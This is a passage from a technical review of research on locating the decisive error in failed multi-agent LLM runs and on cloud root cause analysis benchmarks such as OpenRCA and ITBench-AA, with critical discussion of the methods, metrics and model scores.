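3. It labels the relations between these steps. One step may build on an earlier one, correct it, repeat it or have nothing to do with it. FALAT then drops steps whose effects never reach the final answer.
4. It keeps up to three candidates, judges whether correcting each would have led to the right answer, and chooses the earliest one that qualifies.
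5. It compares this choice with the two steps on either side and argues for and against each.

In the rainfall example, FALAT should rule out the crash as the cause because step 6 corrected it, and trace the wrong average back to the June figures. A model makes the judgment in stage 4, and FALAT does not test it by rerunning the agents with the corrected step.

The procedure seems to help. With MiniMax 2.5 as the underlying model, FALAT's step accuracy on the algorithm-generated trajectories was 46.0%, compared with 37.3% for CHIEF, an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes. In tests with GPT-5.4-Mini, leaving out the summaries lowered step accuracy from 42.0% to 31.7%. Leaving out the written expectations lowered it to 36.5%, but made no difference to step accuracy on the hand-crafted trajectories. Rafi and colleagues did not compare FALAT with asking the same underlying models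 directly, so we don't know how much better it is than simply asking.

They also report that FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 came within five steps of the labelled error in 53.4% of the hand-crafted trajectories, which they take as a sign that it usually finds roughly the right part of the trajectory. But the median hand-crafted trajectory has only 32 steps, and a range of five steps either way covers 11 of them, so a random guess in a trajectory of that length would fall within the range up to about a third of the time.

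Rafi and colleagues concluded that stronger models alone are not enough for reliable step-level attribution. The newer models weaken that conclusion because they reach similar or higher scores without any special procedure. However, Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted trajectories. Opus 4.8's 39.3% would then be 11 of the 28 hand-crafted trajectories, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 58%, which includes FALAT's 29.1%.

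The five frontier models had a step accuracy of 43% to 52% on the algorithm-generated trajectories and 25% to 39% on the hand-crafted ones. The seven small open models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which have up to 7 billion parameters, scored at most 22% and 11%. Zheng and colleagues see no clear trend with model size or ability, which is true among the small models but not when they are compared with the frontier models. Even for the frontier models, naming the agent is much easier than naming the step.

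### What small models register but do not report

Zheng and colleagues asked whether small models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it in their answers. They ran each trajectory through a model and recorded its hidden state at the end of every step. They trained a probe to separate the labelled decisive steps from the others. On a new trajectory, they predict that the decisive step is the one with the highest probe score.

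The probes did much better than the models' own answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe reached 47.6% step accuracy on the algorithm-generated trajectories, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. On the hand-crafted trajectories, the probe reached 28.6%, compared with 7.1% for the best prompting method. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

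The comparison is uneven because the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. In the algorithm-generated trajectories, the decisive error is on average the fourth of about nine steps, and hidden states can carry information about a step's position and the agent that took it. Part of the probes' advantage could therefore come from learning where errors usually occur. A classifier given only position and agent would show how large that part is. As with the Gnosis network, the model does not necessarily use the patterns that a classifier can find.

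The researchers' second experiment addresses this last point by changing the model's answer. They call the method grafting, and it works on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones:

1. Using labelled trajectories, they find "locator" heads, which put most of their attention on the decisive step when the model is about to answer.
2. They find "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives.
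3. On a new trajectory, up to five locator heads vote for a step. The researchers then adjust the writer heads to push the model towards that step's number.

Grafting produced higher step accuracy than the best prompting method for all seven models on both sets of trajectories. It doubled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the algorithm-generated trajectories to 30.2%, but raised its accuracy on the hand-crafted ones only from 7.1% to 10.7%, a difference of one trajectory.

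Grafting gives better evidence than the probes do that the models' own attention carries useful information, because it needs no labels for the trajectory being tested. But the researchers used labels to choose the attention heads, and if errors often occur at an early step, a head that always attended to that step would also seem to locate them. The results also provide little evidence about frontier models, which are already better at locating errors when asked. Zheng and colleagues could not examine the hidden states of the closed models they tested.

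### Attribution without labelled steps

An automatic test can often establish that a run failed, but people need a long time to find the decisive step. SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses a collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the errors.

SOAP first runs each step through an open model and averages the hidden states into one list of numbers, v. Even in failed runs, most steps are ordinary. SOAP therefore uses a standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, to find the main directions in which steps vary. The strongest directions tend to reflect shared features such as formatting and style, and the weakest may be noise, so SOAP uses a selected band of directions. It scores each step by

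S = 1 / (q + ε)

Here q is the average squared size of v along the chosen directions, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Decisive errors tend to have a small q and therefore a high score.

Later steps can score even higher than the step that caused the trouble. In one Who&When trajectory, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spent the following steps trying to recover. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. To correct for it, SOAP measures how much attention each later step t pays to an earlier step i, written w, and gives the earlier step credit for suspicious steps that depend on it:

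Bᵢ = Σ wᵢₜSₜ / Σ wᵢₜ

final score = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

The sums cover all later steps, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the searcher's wrong copy in the rainfall run scores 0.5 and the planner's final report scores 0.8. If the report depends on the copied figures with weight 0.6, and another later step, which scores 0.4, depends on them with weight 0.2, then B is (0.48 + 0.08) / 0.8 = 0.7. With γ = 0.6, the wrong copy's score rises to 0.92. The final report's score stays at 0.8 because no steps come after it.

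With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the open model, SOAP reached 47.6% step accuracy on the algorithm-generated trajectories of Who&When and 34.5% on the hand-crafted ones. These scores are close to the frontier models' scores, although the test trajectories may not have been the same. Without the attention correction, SOAP scored 39.2% on the algorithm-generated set. On CORRECT-Error, a much larger collection, the correction added only 0.4 points.

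SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset, and used its labelled steps to choose the model layer, the band of directions and γ. The choice of band matters a great deal. Using the strongest directions instead would have given the same uncorrected score on the hand-crafted trajectories (33.3%), but only 12.7% on the algorithm-generated ones. A developer without labelled trajectories would have to take the settings from another system. That may be possible, since a version built on the hand-crafted Who&When trajectories scored 21.0% on a different benchmark, compared with 23.2% for one built on that benchmark's own data.

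The open model in these tests again analysed other systems' trajectories. SOAP could also run on the model that produced a trajectory, if that model's hidden states are available, but the method does not involve prompting the model for a diagnosis.

### When several steps could be the cause

All these scores depend on a single labelled step per trajectory, but people may reasonably label different steps. In the rainfall run, one engineer might blame the searcher for copying the wrong column, and another might blame the planner for not asking anyone to check the figures. On trajectories with two equally defensible causes, where the benchmark accepts only one, a method that always finds a defensible cause will score about 50%.

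*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) measured how often experts disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. Three annotators with experience in AI engineering independently examined 289 failed trajectories and marked every step they thought had contributed. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three annotators, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Some disagreements were about strategy, such as whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code.

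These percentages don't show how often the experts disagreed about the main cause, because each expert could mark any number of steps. If all three agree on the main cause but each also marks two minor errors that the others don't, only one of the seven marked steps (14%) has full agreement.

To test models, In and colleagues had each one analyse a trajectory three times, and ranked the steps by how often the model marked them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit for putting the most widely marked steps near the top:

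DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here gᵢ is the value of the step ranked in place i, and nDCG divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted systems, where a random ranking scored 0.13. It scored 0.79 on automatically assembled systems, where a random ranking scored 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models' earlier results were poor because of the assumption that a failure has a single cause, not because the models lacked ability.

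That conclusion goes too far, because In and colleagues changed both the labels and the measure at once. If a trajectory has one important step and a model ranks it second, the model's step accuracy is 0 but its nDCG is 1 / log₂ 3, or 0.63. The small model Qwen3-8B had a step accuracy of 5.6% on Who&When's algorithm-generated trajectories, but an nDCG of 0.67 on In and colleagues' automatically assembled systems. Fairer labels may explain some of this difference, but a more lenient measure would also produce much of it.

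The best Who&When scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark accepts only one answer for each failure. A model with a step accuracy of 50% could be wrong half the time, or it could often choose a reasonable cause that the annotators did not.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Researchers can avoid relying on disputed labels by testing whether an explanation of a failure predicts other failures. If an agent failed because of a particular habit, it should make the same mistake in other tasks that allow it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. A separately configured language model diagnoses the failed run, so the agent does not explain its own failure.

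The explanation has four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it, and a correction. For the rainfall run, the action might be copying figures without checking the heading, and the trigger a table with similar columns side by side. ProbeAgent then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds new tasks, called siblings, that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. A sibling might ask for sales figures from a table with adjacent columns for two quarters.
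2. It runs a reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail. Another model then checks for shortcuts, missing instructions and similar defects.
3. The original agent attempts each sibling, up to three times in the main search, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs.
4. If at least three siblings were usable and the error recurred in two thirds or more of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's behaviour. If it recurred in none, ProbeAgent calls it task-specific. Anything in between is weak evidence.

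The checks on new tasks were necessary. In 1,451 rounds of task building, running the two solutions eliminated 349 candidates, and the review eliminated another 638. The most common defect was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations in this way:

| Outcome | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
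| It recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in none | 48 |
| Too few siblings to decide | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, 48 described an error that never recurred. A developer who changed an agent after reading one failed trajectory would therefore often be correcting something the agent rarely does. These 48 explanations aren't necessarily wrong, though, because an error that arose by chance or from an unusual feature of the task could still have caused the original failure.

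The recurrence requirement is also less demanding than it sounds, because a sibling counts if the error occurs in any of its attempts. An agent that makes an error in 30% of its attempts would make that error at least once in three attempts on about 66% of siblings. With three siblings, the error would meet the two-thirds rule about 73% of the time. "Agent behaviour" can therefore include errors that the agent usually avoids.

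An error can also recur in many tasks without being decisive in the run that first revealed it. The coder in the rainfall example might often make typing errors, and sibling tasks would confirm this, but its typing error did not cause the wrong average. A developer can test a cause directly by correcting the suspected step, letting the agents continue from there and checking whether they reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues cite DoVer, a system that tests hypotheses about failures this way. This test fits the definition of a decisive error more closely than either a label or a recurring mistake. However, the developer needs to be able to restart the task from the middle and to repeat the test several times, since agents may succeed or fail by chance after the same correction.

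## Finding the cause of a cloud failure in recorded data

The longest trajectory in Who&When has 130 steps, but half an hour of records from a large cloud service can take up about 2 GB. These records are often the only evidence available for diagnosing a failure, because nobody can rerun it with one step corrected. Root cause analysis of these records tests how well a model can diagnose an outside system rather than how well it knows itself.

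Suppose an online shop runs as a set of small programs, called services, that call one another over a network. At 14:02 the disk that holds the order database fills up. The database slows down, so the order service waits for it, and the checkout service waits for the order service. At 14:07 checkout requests start to time out, and an alert fires in the checkout service. Engineers use the term "propagation" for this spread of a fault from one service to another. Restarting the checkout service would not help, because the problem is the full disk.

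The evidence is in the shop's telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself:

| Telemetry | What it contains | In this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Numbers measured at regular intervals | Disk use reaches 100% at 14:02, and checkout errors jump at 14:07 |
| Logs | Messages written by each program | The database reports that it cannot write to its disk |
| Traces | The route and timing of single requests | Checkout waits for the order service, which waits for the database |

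An engineer could follow a trace from checkout to the database and then look at the database's disk. But in a real system, hundreds of other measurements may change at the same time, and the largest change is often a symptom.

### OpenRCA

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with over 68 GB of telemetry. For each failure, a model receives a 30-minute window and has to identify one or more of three elements: the component where the failure started, the time it started and the reason. An answer scores a point only if every requested element is right, with the time correct to within a minute. The prompt lists all the possible components and reasons.

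No model can read this much telemetry at once, so the researchers built RCA-agent, a pair of agents. A controller decides what to examine, and an executor writes and runs Python code on the data and reports back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with this system, at 11.34%, or 38 of the 335 failures. It scored 3.88% when given a sample of the telemetry in its prompt instead, and 5.37% when engineers had first picked out the most useful metrics.

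Some of these scores are close to what random guessing would achieve. The telecom failures involve 15 components and five reasons, so a random guess would get the component right one time in 15 and the reason one time in five. A random time would be close enough to count as correct about one time in 15. If all combinations of these elements are equally common, random answers would score about 5% on the telecom failures and 3.5% on the whole benchmark, or slightly less because some windows contain two failures.

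### Current scores

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in RCA-agent, and the best scored 12.5%. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 in the same agent, and its results for the separate systems add up to 74 of the 335 failures, or about 22%. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but only on the latest fifth of the failures from each system.

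| Model and agent | Failures tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RCA-agent | All | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RCA-agent | All | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2, RCA-agent | All | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, RCA-agent | Latest fifth | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Latest fifth | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex with OpsHarness | Latest fifth | 58.0% |

The scores on the latest fifth are averages over the three systems, so the 11 or so telecom failures together count as much as the 30 or so market failures. Solving one more telecom failure would raise the average by 3 points. These scores are therefore not directly comparable with the scores on all 335 failures. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard lists a self-reported 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

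Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent and was not specially designed for this task. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did better in Codex than in RCA-agent. DeepSeek-V4 did worse in Codex (20.2% against 28.0%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well in RCA-agent and in Anthropic's Claude Code. Huang and colleagues conclude that general agents now beat specialized ones, but that conclusion depends partly on RCA-agent's very poor results on a second benchmark, RCAEval.

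The researchers built OpsHarness, which gives a general agent notes and tools for one system. It learns from earlier diagnoses whose true causes are known, and keeps a change only if it helps on the failures it came from and does no harm on others. With learning switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 42.6% with OpsHarness, slightly less than with Codex alone, so the whole gain on OpenRCA came from what OpsHarness had learned from the earlier failures.

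One of the general agent's mistakes shows why such experience matters. Response times in the telecom system rose sharply at about 02:15. The agent blamed a count of network errors on one machine, which had jumped more than anything else. An engineer who knew the system would have ignored that count because it was always erratic under heavy load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in a container (an isolated environment for running a program), where the load had risen only modestly but was normally close to zero.

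Models also score poorly on other diagnosis benchmarks. Frontier models score below 50% on *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* reports that the best models found the root cause in only 25% of 1,079 incidents and named an implausible one in up to 40%. Traversal sells its own diagnosis software, so it stands to benefit from low scores for general models.

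### Right answers without the causal path

A model can name the right component without diagnosing the failure. In the shop example, it might see the word "database" in an error message and answer "the database" without checking the disk or working out how the database affects checkout. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls this "keyword luck". An engineer who trusted the answer might restart the database, but the disk would still be full.

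A diagnosis is grounded if it is correct and the evidence the model collected supports it. To test for this, researchers need to know how the fault really spread, which is hard to reconstruct from the symptoms of an ordinary failure. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, avoided the problem by using faults that testers had caused on purpose. Because the cause is known, the labelling can run forward from cause to effect. For the shop, it would work like this:

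1. Testers fill the database's disk, so they know the component, the time and the reason.
2. They check which services that depend on the database became abnormal afterwards, and find that the order service slowed down.
3. They repeat the check from the order service and reach the checkout service, where the alert fired.
4. They record the path as database → order service → checkout service. A service that was busy for some unrelated reason is not on it.

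Fang and colleagues labelled 500 failures in this way and tested 11 frontier models. On average, the models named exactly the right set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one faulty service correctly in 76.0%, but connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. If both percentages refer to all cases, as the wording suggests, about 19% of the diagnoses that named a faulty service correctly lacked a verified path (14.5 of 76.0 percentage points).

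The 76.0% figure is lenient because an answer can count even if it also names healthy services. The gap between 76.0% and 20.7% means models often found part of the answer but missed another faulty service or named a healthy one. Failing to explain the path is a separate and smaller problem.

Lu, Fang and colleagues examined the path in more detail in *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), using 500 failures from RCABench. That benchmark, described in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), was built by injecting 9,152 faults and keeping the 1,430 that visibly affected users. Lu and colleagues worked out the true path for each failure, accepting a link only if abnormal telemetry from the time of the fault supported it. They then ran nine agent designs with Qwen3.5-Plus, and one of them again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, producing 5,000 trajectories.

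They scored the services and the links separately. For the links, if E is the set of links that the agent reports and E* is the true set, then

edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

The shop's true path has two links, database → order service and order service → checkout. Suppose an agent reports database → order service and database → checkout. It found all three services, so its score for services (node F1) is 1. But only one of its two links is right, so its score for links (edge F1) is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

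The agents had to name only the faulty service, not the time or reason, so their accuracy was much higher than on OpenRCA. With a general research agent called ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-Plus found the right service in 79.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90.0%. But when they found the right service, they described how the fault spread about equally well, with edge F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.67.

Edge F1 is an imperfect measure of grounding because an agent can guess part of a correct path. The agents drew the path in a final summary and did not have to check every link in it. RCABench also runs on TrainTicket, a public demonstration application, so a model might know from its training which services usually call each other. A stricter test is whether the agent looked at evidence for each link.

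Comparing a written diagnosis with a reference text is even less reliable. Suppose the reference is "A full disk on the orders database slowed checkout". The answer "A full disk on the payments database slowed checkout" matches eight of its nine words but names the wrong database. "The order store ran out of space" is right but shares almost no words with the reference. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier evaluations scored diagnoses by similarity of wording or meaning, which can hide partly wrong answers.

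### How the reasoning breaks down

Kim and colleagues ran their five models on all 335 OpenRCA failures, which gave 1,675 runs. An analysis agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 examined the runs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component, and people checked its classifications. The researchers found 12 types of failure. Seven of them concern a single agent's reasoning or code:

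| Failure | Share of runs | Range across models | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the data | 71% | 67–80% | Reading slow database writes as a surge in customers |
| Leaving out relevant components or metrics | 64% | 54–74% | Checking processors but never disks |
| Taking a symptom for the cause | 40% | 34–45% | Blaming checkout because it has the most errors |
| Writing faulty code | 27% | 2–66% | A program that crashes while loading the logs |
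| Using only one kind of telemetry | 27% | 12–39% | Reading metrics but no logs or traces |
| Looking at the wrong time | 23% | 14–34% | Reading 14:02 in the wrong time zone |
| Not cross-checking a finding | 19% | 12–35% | Accepting a slow service as the cause without opening a trace |

Three more types of failure occur between the controller and the executor: code that does not match the instruction, pointless repetition, and misunderstanding what a result represents. The other two are running out of memory and running out of steps.

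Misinterpretation and incomplete exploration were common in all five models, while code errors ranged from 1.8% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because the models differ in maker, ability and price, Kim and colleagues conclude that the shared agent design causes the persistent failures. However, they tested only one agent design, so a weakness common to all five models would explain the results equally well. GPT-5.2 scored 22.1% in the same agent, so a newer model can do much better without a change to the design. Kim and colleagues also do not compare successful and failed runs, so a common failure type may not be the one that prevents the most correct answers.

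To try to reduce the agent's diagnostic errors, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 two new prompts on 70 of the bank failures. One prompt required an explicit hypothesis for each group of metrics. The agent then examined metrics it had previously ignored, but it misinterpreted metrics about as often as before. The other prompt described the common mistakes and warned against them. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same mistakes.

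Changing how the two agents communicate had more effect. In the original design, the controller received only a summary of the executor's findings. Kim and colleagues had the executor also return its code, full output and error messages, and had the controller share its analysis and overall aim. Communication failures fell by about 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5 mini, and the average run took 22.3% less time. A separate program that monitored memory use eliminated out-of-memory crashes.

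But better communication hardly changed the number of correct diagnoses. On 41 bank failures, GPT-5 mini went from no correct diagnoses to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three, and Solar Pro 2 from two to three. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The new protocol also didn't address misinterpretation, the most common failure. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate module for that, which would check the agent's interpretation against the raw data.

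Lu and colleagues found similar mistakes in other agents. They classified the mistakes in the 154 ThinkDepth.ai runs that named the wrong service, 104 with Qwen3.5-Plus and 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen more often failed to collect evidence. In 63.5% of its failed runs, compared with 34.0% of Sonnet's, it never checked the resources or status of a specific named component. Sonnet more often collected the evidence and misread it. In 86.0% of its failed runs, compared with 61.5% of Qwen's, it misunderstood what a measurement meant for a service, for example by confusing the service that makes a request with the one that receives it.

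Qwen treated missing data as a sign of health in 44.2% of its failed runs, and Sonnet did so in 30.0%. If the full disk also stopped the shop's database from reporting errors, an agent making this mistake would see no errors and conclude that the only faulty component was healthy. Successful runs, which these percentages exclude, may contain some of the same mistakes.

Qwen's failed runs in ThinkDepth.ai were longer than its successful ones, averaging 50.7 rounds of queries compared with 43.1. Its accuracy also fell from 85.5% when the fault was two links from the alert to 57.1% when it was five links away, while Sonnet's stayed between 85.7% and 96.8%. The most distant group seems to contain only 21 failures, so the size of Sonnet's advantage there is uncertain.

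Lu and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues about where to look for improvement. They call the model the dominant factor among the best agents. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet raised accuracy by 10.8 points, while the three best designs using Qwen were within 2 points of each other. But across all nine designs, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 79.6%. A poor design can therefore lower accuracy by more than switching models raises it, but the model seems to matter more once the agent can investigate freely.

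Lu and colleagues also built DiagGuard, which adds one component to tie a diagnosis to evidence and another to verify the diagnosis. On two other benchmarks, it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in every combination of model and agent they tested. Building checks into the diagnosis seems to work better than only warning the agent about its likely mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did, although the two projects used different models and failures.

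An agent that starts from raw telemetry can reason soundly and still fail because it wrote bad code or overlooked a file. To study the reasoning by itself, Riddell and colleagues used ordinary programs to turn the telemetry into a short list of alerts. For instance, a metric raised an alert when it was more than three standard deviations from its mean. If database writes take 20 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a write that took more than 35 milliseconds would raise an alert. The model received the alerts and a map of the system's components and their connections. It had to name the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which the fault spread.

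The researchers tested six open models on failures from OpenRCA and another collection, GAIA. Each model worked in three ways: alternating between reasoning and tool use, making a plan and then carrying it out, and answering immediately without tools. The 48,000 runs cover far fewer distinct failures because the researchers repeated each failure under different conditions. A language model checked the reasoning for 16 types of error, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Reasoning can therefore go wrong even when the alert programs have already found the abnormal data. Because the alert programs do this part of the diagnosis, the results do not show how well a model would do with raw telemetry.

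### Whether the telemetry contains the answer

Low scores on OpenRCA might also mean that some of the labelled causes can't be found in the data. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* raises this objection. To guard against this problem, Xu and colleagues had three engineers check whether the telemetry supported each label, which reduced the collection from 412 failures to 335.

Gopal and Krishnan examined 70 failures from one of the market's two deployments (separate copies of the same system). They gave GPT-5.2 the right answer for each failure and asked it to find a chain of evidence leading to that answer. The labelled component had abnormal metrics in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 the abnormality fell within a minute of the labelled time.

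This does not establish that anyone could have found the cause without the label. If 20 components were abnormal in the same minute, the evidence would include the right one but not show which it was. A model that already knows the answer can also argue convincingly for it from evidence that fits other answers equally well. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this limit, and the two engineers who checked a sample of the model's judgments had also seen the answers. A better test would be to have engineers diagnose the failures without the labels and count how often they identify the labeled cause.

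Indirect evidence comes from adding knowledge while keeping the data the same. Gopal and Krishnan had GPT-5.2 use its analyses of the first deployment to write rules about which signs point to which fault. Applying these rules to 78 failures from the second deployment raised the score from 14.1% (11 solved) to 35.9% (28 solved). Rules the model wrote from only the fault names and the list of metrics raised the score to just 19.2%.

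Many of the failures the model had missed could therefore be diagnosed from the telemetry, but the model lacked knowledge of the system. The rules may also have helped it guess which answers are common in this benchmark, so the gain could overstate the improvement in diagnosis. The result agrees with the gain from OpsHarness, which also came from experience with the same systems.

General advice about diagnosis can be harmful if it does not fit the data. Gopal and Krishnan originally instructed the model to prefer the earliest abnormality as the cause. This would work in the shop, where the disk filled up before anything else went wrong. But in OpenRCA, the model placed 53% of its start times on the second deployment at the very edge of the window, perhaps because a window may begin while the system is still recovering from an earlier failure. Without this instruction, the share fell to 15%,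 the median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34, and the number of solved failures rose from 11 to 19. These figures come from a single run.

### Faults in the data itself

In OpenRCA and RCABench, a component malfunctions and leaves signs in the telemetry. But a data pipeline, a series of programs that turn raw data into tables and reports, can produce a wrong result while every program runs normally. Suppose one of the shop's tables lists some orders twice, and the daily sales report built from it shows too much revenue. No service slows down and no alert fires, so the agent has to trace the wrong total back to the table with the duplicates.

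*DataTrace* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this task. The agent has to find the faulty data object, such as a table, by following provenance records, which show what data each object was made from. In the shop, the provenance path might run from the order table through a table of daily totals to the report. A program derives this path, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from abnormal metrics and logs, as it would in a cloud failure.

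*DataTrace* also scores the evidence and reasoning behind each answer and uses this score as a reward in training. A supported diagnosis therefore receives a higher reward than a lucky guess, unlike in the reasoning training that Xi and colleagues criticized. The higher reward encourages the agent to open the order table and find the duplicates before it names the table as the cause.

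## Comparing general test scores with incident diagnosis

Models that score poorly on OpenRCA do very well on many general tests. Checking whether general ability carries over to diagnosis requires scores for the same models on both kinds of test. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has published both since May 2026, when it launched ITBench-AA with IBM.

ITBench-AA has 59 incidents from site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. All of them occur in Kubernetes, software that runs programs in containers across many machines. For each incident, the agent receives a recorded snapshot of alerts, events, logs, metrics and traces, and a map of the system's components. It has up to 100 turns to investigate with shell commands, and then submits the smallest set of components that independently caused the incident. All the models use the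 same agent program and attempt each incident three times.

In one of the public tasks, users cannot reach part of a website. The alerts show when the problem occurred, and the traces and logs narrow it down to traffic to the frontend. The configuration files contain a network policy (a rule about which connections are allowed) that blocks the frontend. The correct answer names that policy.

### Every cause before any credit

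Artificial Analysis and IBM call their measure average precision at full recall. Recall is the share of the true causes that the model names, and precision is the share of the named components that are true causes. The model scores 0 if it misses any cause. If it finds them all, its score is its precision:

score = true causes named / all components named

Suppose a network policy and a memory limit together caused an incident.

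| Answer | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Both causes and two symptoms | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| The network policy only | 50% | 100% | 0 |

A model therefore has to judge how likely each suspect is. Suppose it is sure of one cause and thinks there is a chance q that a second component is also a cause. Its expected scores are

listing both: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q

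listing only the first: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q

A model should add the second component only if q is above one third. Most models overestimate the chance that their own code works, and a model that overestimates q in the same way will list too many components.

The average score does not show what kind of mistake a model makes. One model could score 47% by finding all the causes in 47% of its attempts and naming nothing else. Another could score 47% by finding all the causes in 94% of its attempts but naming one wrong component for every right one. An engineer would find the second model much more useful, because she could check a short list of components.

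### Longer investigations

At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47%, GPT-5.5 46% and Qwen3.7 Max 42%. With 59 incidents, the standard error of a score near 50% can be as high as 6.5 percentage points, so these three scores are too close to rank reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30%, although it investigated for much longer than GPT-5.5.

| Model | Average turns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 46% |
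| Gemma 4 31B | 58 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83 | 30% |

According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that investigate too much tend to also name symptoms that occurred alongside the fault. Sometimes they name the tool that testers used to create the fault, such as a Chaos Mesh controller. If a model names both the real fault and this controller, its score falls to 0.5. That penalty has little relevance to diagnosis in ordinary use, where most faults do not come from a testing tool.

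A comparison of three models cannot show that any of them would have done better by stopping sooner, because a model may take more turns when it has already gone wrong. Lu and colleagues also found that Qwen's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but this could be because the failures it was diagnosing in those runs were harder, which would explain both the length and the wrong answers.

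A short investigation is not always a good sign, because a model can finish quickly either by finding the cause efficiently or by looking at very little. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra uses the fewest turns, at 12.9 per incident. The next two are Grok 4.1 Fast (14.4) and GPT-5.4 mini (15.0), both with reasoning off.

### The same models on general tests

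Artificial Analysis also combines the results of its general tests into an index. On 17 April, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57 points each. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60.

The table adds two of the company's tests: GPQA Diamond, with 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions from experts in many subjects. The Opus scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.7*. The GPT-5.5 scores come from LLMBase's *GPT-5.5 (xhigh)*, which republishes the company's results. "Max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons.

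| Model and setting | General index, April 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | ITBench-AA, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 93.5% | 44.3% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 57 | 91.4% | 42.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | Higher than Opus 4.7 | Higher than Opus 4.7 | 30% |

Gemini tied with Opus on the index and beat it on both sets of questions, but scored 17 points lower on ITBench-AA. That gap is almost twice its standard error, even by a cautious calculation that ignores that both models attempted the same incidents. So ranking high on general tests did not guarantee ranking high in diagnosis. GPT-5.5 also did clearly better than Opus on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks (60.6% against 51.5%), but not on ITBench-AA.

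The difference in level is harder to interpret than the difference in rank. Percentages on different tests have no common scale, so Opus's 91.4% on science questions and 47% in diagnosis are not enough to conclude that diagnosis is a special weakness. Opus scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.0% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Its diagnosis score, from ITBench-AA, is in the middle of this range and close to its score on Humanity's Last Exam.

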